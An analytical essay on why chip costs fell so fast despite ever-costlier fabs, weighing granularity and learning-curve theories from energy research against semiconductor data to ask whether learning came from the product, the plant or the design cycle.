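# Why chips improved fast although they are made in enormous plants, and which unit of production drives learning

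## How chips are made and how their improvement is measured

A computer chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries a complete electronic circuit. Its main components are transistors, tiny switches that turn a current on and off, and a modern processor holds billions of them. Since the first chips appeared around 1960, the cost of a transistor has fallen more than a million-fold. Over the same period, the plants that make chips have become steadily more expensive, and a new one now costs around $20 billion. People who study how technologies get cheaper often link fast improvement to small, cheap things made in great numbers, a description that fits chips but not the plants that make them.

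### From design to finished part

Work on a chip begins at a design company such as Nvidia. Its engineers decide what the chip should do, then use specialised software to set the position of every transistor and wire. They send the finished design to the plant that will make the chip, a step called tape-out. The manufacturer turns the design into a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern of one layer of the chip. Changes after tape-out are slow and costly because they can require new masks.

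A fab is a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers. Some companies, such as Intel, both design chips and run fabs. Others own no fab and send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). It started in 1987 as the world's first contract manufacturer of chips, with $100 million from the Taiwanese government to help build a plant (Bown and Wang 2024, *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*). Much of the industry has since split into design firms and foundries, so people who gain experience designing chips often work for different firms than people who gain it making them.

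Fabs make chips on wafers, thin silicon discs that measure 300 millimetres across in modern plants. Lithography sets the pace for the other steps, according to *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004). In this step, a machine called a scanner uses light to copy a mask's pattern onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch material away, deposit new films, heat the wafer and polish it flat. All of this happens in rooms that keep out dust, because a single speck can ruin a circuit. The wafer then returns to the scanner for the next layer, and the cycle repeats dozens of times over several months.

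A finished wafer holds many copies of the same chip, and each copy is a die. Some dies have defects and go to scrap. The share that works is the yield, and it depends heavily on die size. Suppose 100 fatal defects land at random on a wafer. About 90% of the dies will have no defect if the wafer carries 1,000 small ones, but only about 37% will if it carries 100 large ones. Yield also rises as a fab gains experience with a particular chip, and the industry usually means this rise when it refers to a learning curve.

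Automatic testers probe the dies on the wafer, a saw cuts the wafer apart, and the good dies go into packages that protect them and connect them to a circuit board. The packaged chips are then tested again. A simple chip needs only one die in its package, but the processors that run AI models need advanced packaging, which joins several dies and stacks of memory into one part.

Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and has a name such as TSMC's N3 or N2. Flamm reports that in the last decades of the twentieth century, a new node typically arrived every three years and made the smallest features about 30% narrower. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly 0.5, each component took up about half its former area. Node names are a poor guide for comparing progress between companies. For example, the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, treats Intel's 10-nanometre node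 as roughly equivalent to the 7-nanometre nodes of TSMC and Samsung.

### Moore's law and Rock's law

Gordon Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company, and later co-founded Intel. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, made the prediction that became Moore's law. He started by asking how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. When a chip has few components, most of its cost is the package, so adding components spreads that cost over more of them. When it has too many, the yield drops and each working component costs more. The cheapest number lies in between. Moore estimated it at 50 in 1965, found that it had roughly doubled every year, and extended the trend by a decade to predict 65,000 in 1975. He also predicted that the cost of a component would fall to a tenth of its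 1965 level by 1970.

As Flamm points out, Moore based this forecast on much bigger chips, not smaller transistors. He thought manufacturers could reach 65,000 components with the feature sizes they already had. In practice, bigger chips accounted for only part of the growth. In 1975 Moore split the roughly 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1960 into its sources. Components had become 32 times denser and chips 20 times larger, which left a factor of about 100 for what Moore called "cleverness", chiefly better use of the space on the chip. He judged that cleverness was nearly exhausted and lowered the forecast to a doubling about every two years.

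Later writers often attribute the two-year figure to the 1965 article, and it is the figure used now. *Moore's Law*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, defines the law as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, with a proportional fall in the cost of each transistor. Chip companies planned their research around that pace, so it has been a target as well as a description.

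A count of transistors is not yet a cost. Flamm links the two with an identity:

cost per component = (processing cost per area of good silicon × area of the chip) ÷ components per chip

Flamm assumes that processing cost per unit of area stays flat, since wafers grew larger as they became more expensive to process. If components per chip quadruple over three years while the chip's area doubles, each chip costs twice as much to process but holds four times as many components. Cost per component therefore halves over the three years, a fall of about 21% a year.

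Actual prices fell faster than the simple calculation implies. According to the quality-adjusted price indexes that Flamm collected, microprocessors got 37.5% cheaper a year between 1975 and 1985, and memory chips 40.4% cheaper. Both declines slowed over the following decade, to 26.7% and 19.9% a year. Between 1995 and 1999 the price of Intel's microprocessors fell by more than 60% a year, a rate that Flamm did not expect to last. Flamm suspected that the error in the simple calculation was its assumption that chips double in area with every node.

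Price records of this kind are an imperfect measure of production cost because a price includes the seller's profit. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so its customers paid about three times what production cost. Forecasts of AI hardware also use price-performance, the computing speed a buyer gets per dollar of hardware. It can improve through better design even when transistors get no cheaper.

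Arthur Rock, an investor who sat on Intel's board, observed that the cost of building a chip plant, or fab, doubles about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law. The economics blog Conversable Economist discusses it alongside Moore's law and describes the industry as a race between rising technical capability and rising construction costs.

### Wright's law

Moore's law and Rock's law describe change per year. Wright's law describes change per unit of experience. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists have since applied the same formula to many products:

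cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first unit, cumulative output is everything that producers have made so far, and b determines how steeply cost falls. Doubling cumulative output multiplies cost by 2^(−b). The percentage fall per doubling is the learning rate:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

At a learning rate of 20%, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. Three doublings of cumulative output, an eightfold rise, reduce cost to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51% of its starting level. This rate is realistic for chips. Bown and Wang cite a 1994 study by Irwin and Klenow of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992, in which unit production cost fell by 20% with every doubling of cumulative output.

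It is hard to tell from price data alone whether prices fell because of time or production. If cumulative output doubles every year, a 20% learning rate and a 20% annual fall produce the same prices. The results differ only when growth in cumulative output speeds up or slows down.

The learning rate also depends on what the analyst counts as output, and Wright's formula does not determine which unit is right. For example, if the total number of wafers a company has ever processed doubles while the total number of transistors it has ever made quadruples, and the cost of a transistor halves, the learning rate is 50% when output is counted in wafers. It is only 29% when output is counted in transistors, because the same halving took two doublings.

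### What plants and transistors cost

Published figures for the cost of a leading-edge fab start at about $10 billion. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2026) gives a range of $10–20 billion, and Bown and Wang put a new plant at around $20 billion. TSMC's plans point to the upper end. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company announced another $100 billion for its Arizona site, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said this would probably build four or more plants, some of them for packaging. That averages at most about $25 billion a plant, though the fabs may well cost more than the packaging plants.

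Much of that money buys equipment. A lithography scanner costs about $200 million, according to *The Price of Independence*, an article from the IET, a British engineering institution. The scanner prints one layer on one wafer about every 30 seconds.

TSMC (2026) reported in January that it spent $40.9 billion on plants and equipment in 2025. In July 2026 it raised its capital budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, about the price of three $20 billion fabs, with 70% to 80% for advanced process technologies. The budget was unchanged in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

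When Intel set up its first manufacturing line in 1968, a piece of production equipment cost about $12,000. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, a speech given thirty years after his original article, Moore (1995) expected that figure to reach $12 million within a couple of years. Fabs then under construction would cost more than $2 billion each, and Moore had come to think that money might limit the industry at least as much as physics.

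Those numbers allow a rough check on Rock's law. The cost of a fab rose tenfold, from $2 billion in 1995 to $20 billion in 2024, or one doubling about every nine years. Had it doubled every four years, a fab would have cost some $300 billion by 2024. The comparison is loose, since plants differ in how many wafers they process and inflation accounts for part of the increase, but the four-year version of the law clearly overstates the rise since the mid-1990s.

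Transistor prices, by contrast, fell, and by a much larger factor. In 1995 a memory chip with more than four million transistors sold for less than one transistor had in 1960. Moore estimated that the cost per transistor had fallen about ten-million-fold. Over 35 years, that averages a tenfold drop every five years, the same pace Moore had forecast in 1965 for the next five years.

This decline may now be slowing. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, by the technology analysis firm Creative Strategies, describes the leading edge as a premium tier of manufacturing that no longer makes transistors cheaper for everyone. Gains in density are shrinking too. TSMC expects its A14 node, due in volume production in 2028, to be close to 20% denser than N2, whereas a new node once doubled density. A forecast for AI hardware therefore cannot simply extend the twentieth-century trend and needs some account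 of what produced it.

The unit that drove the learning could be the product, the production plant or the design cycle. If it was the product, meaning the transistor or die that fabs make in enormous numbers, chips are an ordinary case of small, cheap, repeated things improving quickly. If it was the plant, chips would be an exception to that pattern, since few units of production are larger or more expensive. If it was the design cycle, the time from one process node or chip design to the next, the size of the product and of the plant would matter less than how soon engineers can try again.

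## What granularity theories claim and whether chips contradict them

Much of the research on size and learning comes from energy, where solar panels have become far cheaper over the past few decades and nuclear reactors have not. In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) compared energy technologies of very different sizes to find which kinds could help cut carbon emissions quickly.

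Wilson and colleagues call a technology granular if its units are small, cheap and easy to replicate, so that output grows by adding more of them. A technology is lumpy if its units are large, costly and hard to divide, so that output tends to grow by building bigger ones. Granularity is a continuous scale, with solar panels near the granular end and nuclear power plants near the lumpy end. Wilson and colleagues measured unit size in megawatts and unit cost in dollars, and used either one as a measure of granularity because the two rise together so closely across their sample.

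The more granular technologies spread through their markets faster, had shorter lifetimes and created more jobs for each unit of energy. They also had higher learning rates, and a line fitted to unit size accounted for about a third of the variation in those rates (R² = 0.33). Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that their simple comparisons omit many variables. They also point to two outliers, nuclear power and flue gas desulphurisation (equipment that removes sulphur from power station exhaust), whose costs rose with experience.

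Every technology in the sample supplies or uses energy, so the study contains no direct evidence about chips. The correlation is also loose enough that it could hold despite a few exceptions, so if chips turned out to be a lumpy technology that learned fast, they would be one more outlier. They are more useful for testing the explanation behind the correlation, which is that small units improve faster because people make so many of them.

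In a second study, *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies*, Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan (2020) found a weaker relationship. They collected published learning rates for 41 energy technologies, from −2% for pumped hydroelectric storage to 39% for central air conditioners. The learning rate fell by about 1.5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in unit size, with an R² of only 0.22. Even so, a modest difference in learning rates matters over a long period of growth. They calculated that a technology growing from one megawatt to one million megawatts ends up more than four times as expensive at a learning rate of 11% as at 17%.

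The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, included a plot of these 41 technologies in its 2022 report. Its caption states that learning from small-scale granular technologies "outperforms" learning from larger supply-side ones. Sweerts and colleagues wrote more cautiously that a relation "might exist". They warned that the published learning rates came from different methods and from technologies at different stages of maturity. Size is also hard to separate from type in their data. Technologies that consume energy, such as appliances and vehicles, tend to be smaller than those that supply it, and they also had a higher average learning rate (20% against 10%).

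### Why there are two learning rates

Energy analysts usually measure cumulative output in megawatts of capacity. Capacity can double because producers build twice as many units or because they make each unit twice as large, and larger units are often cheaper per megawatt. Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025), in *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology*, explain the saving with the example of a spherical tank. Its volume grows faster than its surface, so a tank that holds eight times as much needs only about four times the material.

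A learning rate per doubling of capacity therefore mixes the effect of experience with the effect of size. To separate them, Wilson and colleagues calculated a de-scaled learning rate, which is the fall in cost per doubling of the number of units after removing the effect of units growing larger. Unit size again explained about a third of the variation (R² = 0.33), but the evidence is weaker. Judging by the reported p-values, the conventional comparison covered roughly 30 technologies and the de-scaled one only about 15, few enough for two outliers to move the fitted line considerably.

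Healey (2015), in *Separating Economies of Scale and Learning Effects in Technology Cost Improvements*, had worked out the method five years earlier and later joined Wilson as a co-author. The calculation starts from a published estimate of how cost per kilowatt depends on unit size:

change in cost due to size = (new average size ÷ old average size)^α

The exponent α is negative when larger units are cheaper per kilowatt. Healey's central estimate for coal plants was −0.15, which means that doubling a unit's size cuts its cost per kilowatt by about 10% (2^(−0.15) ≈ 0.90). For each year, Healey calculated how much the change in average unit size should have changed the cost and subtracted that from the actual change. Healey then added up the remainders to get a new cost series and compared it with the cumulative number of units.

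The results for coal plants and solar modules, the factory-made panels, show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Fall in cost, from Healey | Coal plants | Solar modules |
|---|---|---|
| Per doubling of capacity | 13% | 23% |
| Per doubling of units | 34% | 30% |
| Per doubling of units, de-scaled | 14% | 16% |
| De-scaled, using the highest and lowest estimates of α | 3% to 29% | 12% to 19% |

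Solar modules learned much faster than coal plants on the conventional measure. Coal learned faster per doubling of units, because its units grew so much larger that their number doubled far fewer times than capacity did. De-scaling puts solar ahead again, by three percentage points instead of nine, but α is uncertain enough that the order could reverse. Two technologies observed over different periods do not overturn the broader correlation, but they suggest that part of the apparent advantage of small units depends on how analysts handle scale.

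Pratama and colleagues also count experience in units, because they think the number of repetitions represents accumulated knowledge better than capacity does. In a hypothetical example, they compare two ways to install 1,000 megawatts of a technology that starts at $100 per kilowatt. One developer builds a thousand 1-megawatt units. The other builds eight 125-megawatt units, which start at $14 per kilowatt. Both finish at $6 per kilowatt, because they assume that doubling the size of a unit saves as much as doubling the number of units. The two savings may not be equal for real technologies. For offshore wind, they found that building more turbines was associated with higher costs, while building larger ones reduced costs.

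### The argument behind the correlation

Wilson and colleagues explain faster learning by saying that granular technologies offer "more opportunities for repetitive, replicative experience". Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. If units are small and cheap, a given sum of money buys more of them.
2. Each extra unit is another repetition of making, installing or using the technology.
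3. Repetition produces learning, which lowers cost.
4. Each technology has one well-defined unit size.

Technologies with smaller units should therefore improve faster. A billion dollars might buy one power plant or ten million solar panels at $100 each, and the people who make the panels get far more practice.

This argument does not explain why Wilson and colleagues found higher learning rates for granular technologies. Making more units produces more doublings of output, but a higher learning rate means that each doubling reduces cost by a larger percentage. Going from one 100-watt panel to ten million of them takes about 23 doublings, which would reduce cost by more than 90% even at a learning rate of 10%. A granular technology could therefore become very cheap with an ordinary learning rate.

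Drawing on earlier work by Dahlgren and others, Sweerts and colleagues argue that makers of small, mass-produced units can introduce improvements more easily and scrap bad designs sooner, so each doubling of production might bring more improvement. This is plausible, but if the benefit comes from trying new versions often, makers may learn less from a million copies of an unchanged design than from a few thousand copies of one that keeps changing.

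### Where chips fit

Chips are hard to reconcile with the premise that each technology has one well-defined unit size. A single die is small and comparatively cheap, while a fab costs billions of dollars and a company cannot buy a small fraction of one. The chip is granular and the fab is lumpy by Wilson and colleagues' definitions, but nobody can make the chip without the fab.

Treating the die as the unit leads to a different prediction from treating the fab as the unit. Sweerts and colleagues fitted a line that gives learning rates above 17% for technologies with units below 10 kilowatts, and below 11% for those with units above 100 megawatts. The comparison with chips is loose, because megawatts are a poor measure of a chip or a fab. But the 20% learning rate that Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips is about what the line gives for very small units and roughly double what it gives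 for very large ones. Chips therefore look like an ordinary granular technology if the unit is the die, and like a striking exception if it is the fab. One match proves little, though, because individual technologies are scattered widely around the line.

The comparison between chips and the energy technologies is also less secure because a processor is small but far from simple. Wilson and colleagues found that cheaper energy-using technologies tend to have fewer parts, so small size in their sample partly reflects simplicity. Other researchers put simplicity ahead of size. According to the podcast Volts, Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt sort clean energy technologies by how complex their design is and how much they need to be customised.

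### Economies of scale in the unit and in manufacturing

Wilson and colleagues never discuss fabs, but they draw a distinction that applies to them. An economy of scale is a saving from doing something on a larger scale. With lumpy technologies, the saving comes from making the unit itself bigger, as when a utility builds a bigger power plant. With granular technologies, it comes from manufacturing, as when a company builds a bigger factory and makes more copies of a small product. Sweerts and colleagues make the same point about batteries, fuel cells and solar modules, which can stay small while the factories that make them grow.

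On this view, the unit is the product rather than the plant that makes it, so tiny chips from an enormous fab contradict the theory no more than small solar panels from a large factory do.

Solar modules are a close parallel. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, wrote an equation for the cost of a module, with variables such as its efficiency, the price of silicon and the size of the factory. They then calculated how much the change in each variable contributed to the fall in cost. Between 2001 and 2012, the output of a typical factory rose from about 13 megawatts of modules a year to 1,000, and the cost of a module fell from $4.08 to $1.08 per watt.

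Factory size enters the equation through the costs of labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment, which made up 57% of the cost of a module in 2001. Kavlak and colleagues assumed that these costs, per module, fall with annual output raised to the power −0.27. The number of modules a typical factory made each year rose about 41-fold. Its output in megawatts rose more, because modules became more powerful. The 41-fold increase alone would reduce the size-dependent costs per module by a little over 60%. In the full calculation, larger factories account for $1.08 of the $3.00 fall in cost per watt, or 36%, which is the basis for Wilson and colleagues' statement that larger factories explain over a third of the fall.

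The share of the price fall explained by factory size depends heavily on the period. Factory size explained only 8% of the much larger fall between 1980 and 2001, from $29.07 to $4.08 per watt, and 11% of the fall from 1980 to 2012. Solar modules were already about seven times cheaper before factories came close to their modern size, so very large plants cannot be the main reason for the early progress.

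Wilson and colleagues use American coal power to represent the lumpy end of the scale. They state that larger plants explain almost three quarters of the fall in its cost between 1908 and 1970, but the study they cite supports a smaller share. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) estimates that larger generating units alone would have reduced construction cost per kilowatt to 58.5% of its 1908 level. The actual cost fell to 20.5%, so size accounts for 41.5 of the 79.5 percentage points of the decline, or about half.

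Even half may be too high, because the effects of these causes multiply. If size cut the cost to 58.5% of its original level, everything else together must have cut the remainder to 35% of itself to reach the final figure. On a logarithmic scale, which compares proportional changes, size explains about a third of the fall. The figure of almost three quarters may come from dividing 58.5 by 79.5, which gives 74% but treats the cost that remained as the cost that size removed. McNerney and colleagues also caution that they took the exponent in their estimate from units built between 1960 and 1980, and it may not suit earlier decades.

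Construction is also only one part of the cost of electricity. Between 1902 and 1970, the total cost of generating electricity from coal fell by 90%. McNerney and colleagues attribute 55% of that fall to plants that turned more of the heat in coal into electricity, 26% to plants that ran for more of the year, and 12% to cheaper construction. Larger units may also have improved efficiency, but this breakdown does not isolate that effect. Coal is still a fair example of a technology that gained from larger units, but it gained less than Wilson and colleagues report.

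### What the distinction saves and what it gives up

The distinction between unit scale and manufacturing scale answers the simplest version of the chip objection. If the product is the unit, the cost of a fab does not make chips lumpy, and the theory predicts fast improvement.

In exchange, repetition has a smaller role in the theory as a cause of falling costs. Kavlak and colleagues attributed 59% of the fall in solar costs between 1980 and 2012 to research and development, 22% to economies of scale and only 7% to learning-by-doing, by which they meant small improvements from repeating routine production. Sorting the causes into these groups takes judgement. For example, they credited thinner silicon wafers to research, although factory experience may have contributed. Their conclusions about the relative importance of each group held up when they tried other plausible ways of sorting the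 causes. Routine repetition therefore seems to have been a minor direct cause of falling costs in solar power, one of the best examples of a granular technology.

Repetition may still have mattered indirectly. Selling many panels brought in money for research and justified larger factories. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies that expanded the solar market accounted for about 60% of the cost decline, including the effect of the private research they encouraged. That supports a link between volume and falling costs, but it suggests the link ran more through investment than through practice.

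This distinction also points to a weakness in the de-scaled learning rate. De-scaling removes the savings from larger units, which matter most for lumpy technologies such as coal plants, but not the savings from larger factories, which matter most for granular ones. A de-scaled comparison between coal plants and solar modules therefore removes much of coal's scale advantage and leaves solar's in place. Wilson and colleagues accept that large production runs partly explain the fast cost reductions of granular technologies on both measures. Some of what they call "true" learning must then be manufacturing scale, and it is hard to say how much of the correlation would remain if factory size were also corrected for.

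This limitation is serious for chips because the factory is so large. Wilson and colleagues also link small units to lower investment risk and easier access to capital. Those advantages may hold for a customer who buys a few processors, but not for a company that has to finance an entire fab to make them.

### Choosing the unit after the fact

A sceptic can object that the history of chips is no evidence for the theory, because this defence lets the theory fit either fast or slow improvement. Chips improved quickly, so supporters can say that the unit is the chip. Had chips improved slowly, supporters could have said that the unit was the fab and counted the slow progress as support.

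Analysts can also choose which unit to count for other technologies. A nuclear reactor contains thousands of near-identical fuel rods, so an analyst who counted rods would classify nuclear power as granular, and its rising costs would be evidence against the theory. The same costs would support the theory if the analyst counted reactors and classified nuclear power as lumpy.

Energy researchers have to choose which unit to measure too. For power stations made up of several generating units, Sweerts and colleagues used the size of one unit rather than the whole station. Healey counted solar power once as modules of about 127 watts and once as complete systems of about 20 kilowatts, roughly 160 times larger. The de-scaled learning rates were 16% and 18%, so in this case the choice made little difference to the rate, though it moves solar a long way along the size axis.

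Elsewhere, cost forecasts depend heavily on how analysts draw the boundaries of a technology. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) studied forecasts for electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. An analyst can assume that all electrolysers share one learning curve or give the two main designs separate curves, and can also separate Chinese from Western manufacturers. Atouife and Jenkins found that these defensible assumptions lead to widely different future costs. Choosing whose experience to pool differs slightly from choosing how large a unit is, but analysts make both choices before fitting any curve.

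The objection is weaker against the original correlation than against its extension to chips. Sweerts and colleagues applied broadly the same idea of a unit to 41 technologies, and nothing suggests that they picked sizes to fit the learning rates. They could have found no correlation or the opposite one, so the theory is testable as a claim about energy technologies. It is hard to refute when someone applies it to a new industry and picks the unit already knowing how fast that industry improved.

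Defining the unit as whatever the customer buys would remove only some of this freedom. A foundry's customer buys processed wafers, a cloud company buys packaged processors, and economists often track the price of a transistor. All three are products, but they differ enormously in size and number.

To test the theory fairly, the analyst should state the rule for choosing the unit before looking at the cost record and apply the same rule to technologies that improved slowly. The analyst should also say which result would count against the theory, because a good fit means little otherwise.

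The test also needs a case in which the candidate units vary separately. For much of the industry's history, chipmakers produced more transistors, built costlier fabs and introduced new process nodes at the same time. Costs fell throughout, so the overall trend cannot show which of the three mattered. A fab that makes one unchanged design in growing numbers is more informative. If its costs keep falling at the usual rate, that supports the product as the unit. If they level off and fall again only when a new version arrives, that supports the design cycle.

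Testing whether learning happens at the level of the plant takes more care, because a large fab may be cheaper per chip from the day it reaches full output, which would be an economy of scale. Plant-level learning would require evidence both that costs keep falling in a fab whose size has not changed and that some of that progress is lost when production moves to a new site.

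## Is the product the unit that matters?

Chips are about as granular as a technology can be if the unit is the product customers buy. *Moore's Law and the race to the bottom* (Hutcheson, 2006) reports that chipmakers shipped 435 billion semiconductor devices in 2004, at an average price of 49 cents, based on data from the market research firm VLSI Research. The world's factories built about 64 million motor vehicles that year. The device count includes simple parts, such as single transistors sold on their own, but the devices together held more than a quintillion transistors.

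According to the product view, chips improved so fast because the industry made so many of them. But a fab makes wafers, dies and transistors together, and their numbers have grown at very different rates. Proponents of the product view need to specify which of these units people learned from making.

### What determines the cost of a transistor

The cost of a transistor is the cost of a processed wafer divided by the number of transistors on its working dies:

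cost per transistor = wafer cost ÷ (dies per wafer × yield × transistors per die)

TSMC's N3 and N2 nodes provide an example. *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (TrendForce, 2025) puts the price of an N3 wafer at around $20,000 and relays a report that N2 wafers cost 10–20% more. TSMC reports that N2 is at least 1.15 times as dense as the previous node, according to *IEDM 2025* (Jones, 2025). The other numbers below are illustrative.

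| | N3 | N2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | $20,000 | $22,000 to $24,000 |
| Dies per wafer, at 100 square millimetres each | 640 | 640 |
| Yield | 80% | 80% |
| Transistors per die | 20 billion | 23 billion |
| Price per billion transistors | $1.95 | $1.87 to $2.04 |

The newer transistor costs the buyer between 4% less and 4% more than the older one.

Practice affects this calculation mainly through yield. If N2 started at a yield of 70%, a billion transistors would cost $2.14 at the lower wafer price, and raising the yield to 80% would cut that by an eighth. But yield cannot exceed 100%, so even a rise from 10% would make transistors at most ten times cheaper, whereas Moore estimated a ten-million-fold fall in their cost by 1995. Experience can also make wafers cheaper to process, but only the number of transistors per die has grown by a factor of millions.

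### How the learning rate depends on the count

Hutcheson's figures are enough to calculate a learning rate for each way of counting. The average transistor sold for about $0.0008 in 1976 and $0.00000013 in 2005. Adjusted for US consumer prices, which rose about 3.4-fold, the price fell 21,000-fold. The table divides this fall among the doublings of cumulative output, measured in three ways, using only the first and last years.

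| What is counted | Growth in cumulative output, 1976–2005 | Doublings | Fall in transistor price per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 175,000-fold | 17.4 | 43% |
| Devices | 82-fold | 6.4 | 79% |
| Silicon area | 34-fold | 5.1 | 86% |

Silicon area is used here instead of the number of wafers, because wafers grew larger over the period. Learning rates of 43% and 86% can both be valid for the same industry over the same years.

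Counting transistors, which seems natural under the product view, can make gains from higher density look like learning from repetition. Suppose a fab processes the same number of wafers every year at the same cost, and each new node doubles the number of transistors on a wafer. Transistor output then doubles with each node and the cost per transistor halves. After a few nodes, an analyst would measure a learning rate close to 50% even if the staff never got better at processing wafers, because higher density raises the count and lowers the cost at the same time.

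Batteries have a milder version of this problem. In *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, Ziegler and Trancik (2020) used price and production records from dozens of sources to calculate learning rates for lithium-ion cells between 1992 and 2016. The learning rate is the percentage by which the price per kilowatt-hour of storage fell with each doubling of output. For cylindrical cells, it was 24.0% when they measured output as the number of cylindrical cells, 21.7% when they included cells of every shape, and 20.1% when they used total energy capacity.

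Most earlier battery studies measured production in energy capacity. Ziegler and Trancik point out that the energy a cell holds has risen partly because of research and production experience, so it may be a result of progress rather than a cause. The same reasoning applies to the number of transistors on a chip, where the effect is far larger. Their figures suggest that the average energy per cell rose roughly fourfold after 1992, while the average number of transistors per device rose almost 5,000-fold between 1976 and 2005.

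The learning rate also depends on which improvements in the product are counted. When Ziegler and Trancik included gains in how much energy battery cells store per unit of volume, the learning rate for cells of all shapes rose from 20% to 27%. A price per transistor similarly leaves out switching speed and power use, both of which improved greatly as transistors shrank.

### Whether shrinking explains the fall

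Shrinking is the main rival to repetition as an explanation. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and its operating voltage by the same factor, a rule now known as Dennard scaling. If both fall to 0.7 of their former value:

- the transistor takes up about half the area;
- it switches in about 0.7 of the time, so it can run about 40% faster;
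- it draws about half the power, because both voltage and current fall to 0.7.

A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors, all of them faster, without producing more heat. These are physical gains, available from the first working transistor of the new size. The rule broke down in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much without transistors leaking current while switched off. Transistors kept shrinking after that, but shrinking them no longer brought the same gains in speed and power.

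Hutcheson's data allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall in price came from shrinking. The narrowest features on a chip shrank from 4,000 nanometres in 1976 to 65 nanometres in 2005, which reduces the area of a given pattern about 3,800-fold. The number of transistors per square centimetre rose about 16,900-fold. The remaining factor of 4.5 comes from tighter layouts, the move from single transistors to integrated circuits, and higher yields. Yields are included because Hutcheson divides all the silicon used by the number of devices that worked. Silicon became only about 19% cheaper per square centimetre after inflation.

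In proportional terms, narrower features therefore account for about 83% of the fall in the price of a transistor. The exact share is uncertain because the feature sizes are those of each year's most advanced process, and many devices used older ones.

Flamm estimated a smaller share for memory chips. Each new generation fitted four times as many bits on a chip. With narrower features alone, the chip would have been twice as large, but designers also stacked parts of the memory cell in three dimensions and added layers of wiring, which kept it to about 1.4 times the size. With constant processing costs, each generation cut the cost of a bit to about 35% of its previous level. Narrower features explain about two thirds of that proportional fall, and better design explains the rest.

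The de-scaled learning rate can be adapted to remove the effect of shrinking transistors. Without the 3,800-fold reduction in area, the price of a transistor would have fallen about 5.5-fold from 1976 to 2005, a learning rate of 9% per doubling of transistors or 24% per doubling of devices. Healey's central estimates for coal plants and solar modules, 14% and 16%, lie between the two. This rough calculation suggests that transistors became so much cheaper mainly because chipmakers kept finding ways to shrink them, and not because chipmakers were exceptionally good at learning from repetition.

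A defender of the product view can reply that the industry had to learn how to shrink transistors. Selling billions of chips paid for the research, and running production lines showed engineers which problems to solve. Both points are reasonable, but they give repetition an indirect role, because making more copies of a 4,000-nanometre transistor does not produce a 65-nanometre one. Over those three decades chipmakers replaced their lithography machines several times, from projection aligners to steppers and then scanners, and each new kind could print finer patterns.

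Repetition probably did more to keep wafers from becoming a growing expense. Flamm cites an estimate that the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon rose 5.5% a year between 1983 and 1998, more than doubling over the period. Flamm's assumption of flat costs therefore depends on rising yields, which would have offset most of the increase.

### Progress over time and progress with output

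Even a perfect count would not separate the effect of output from the effect of time. Suppose cumulative output grows at a steady rate g and cost falls at a steady rate m:

cumulative output = e^(gt)

cost = e^(−mt) = (cumulative output)^(−m/g)

The second line is Wright's law with an exponent of m/g, but it can hold even if output has no effect on cost. Lower costs can also raise output, because customers buy more transistors when they are cheaper.

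Battery prices show the same ambiguity. Ziegler and Trancik found that the price of lithium-ion cells fitted three patterns reasonably well: a fall of 13% a year, a fall of 20% for each doubling of cells produced, and a fall of 40% for each doubling of patent filings. Cylindrical cells fell in price at almost the same annual rate as all cells, but their learning rate was higher, at 24%, because their production grew more slowly.

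According to Hutcheson's figures, the inflation-adjusted price of a transistor fell by about 26% a year from 1990 to 1995 and by about 40% a year from 1995 to 2000. If making more chips had driven this acceleration, cumulative output should have grown faster in the second period. But the cumulative number of devices grew by 76% in the first period and 70% in the second, and cumulative silicon area grew by 67% and then 65%. Only the cumulative number of transistors grew faster in the second period, and it would have done so anyway if transistors had shrunk faster.

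The acceleration is also evidence against a fixed annual rate of progress. Flamm links part of it to new process nodes, which began to arrive every two years instead of every three in the mid-1990s. Flamm calculates that this change could raise the sustainable fall in cost per component from 30% a year to about 41%.

Actual prices fell faster still. Flamm uses quality-adjusted indexes, which for these years compare the price of the same chip model from one quarter to the next so that a shift towards better chips does not look like inflation:

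| Annual fall in quality-adjusted price, from Flamm | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 11.9% (1991–1995) | 64.0% (1995–1998) |
| Intel microprocessors | 47.0% (1993–1995) | 61.6% (1995–1999) |

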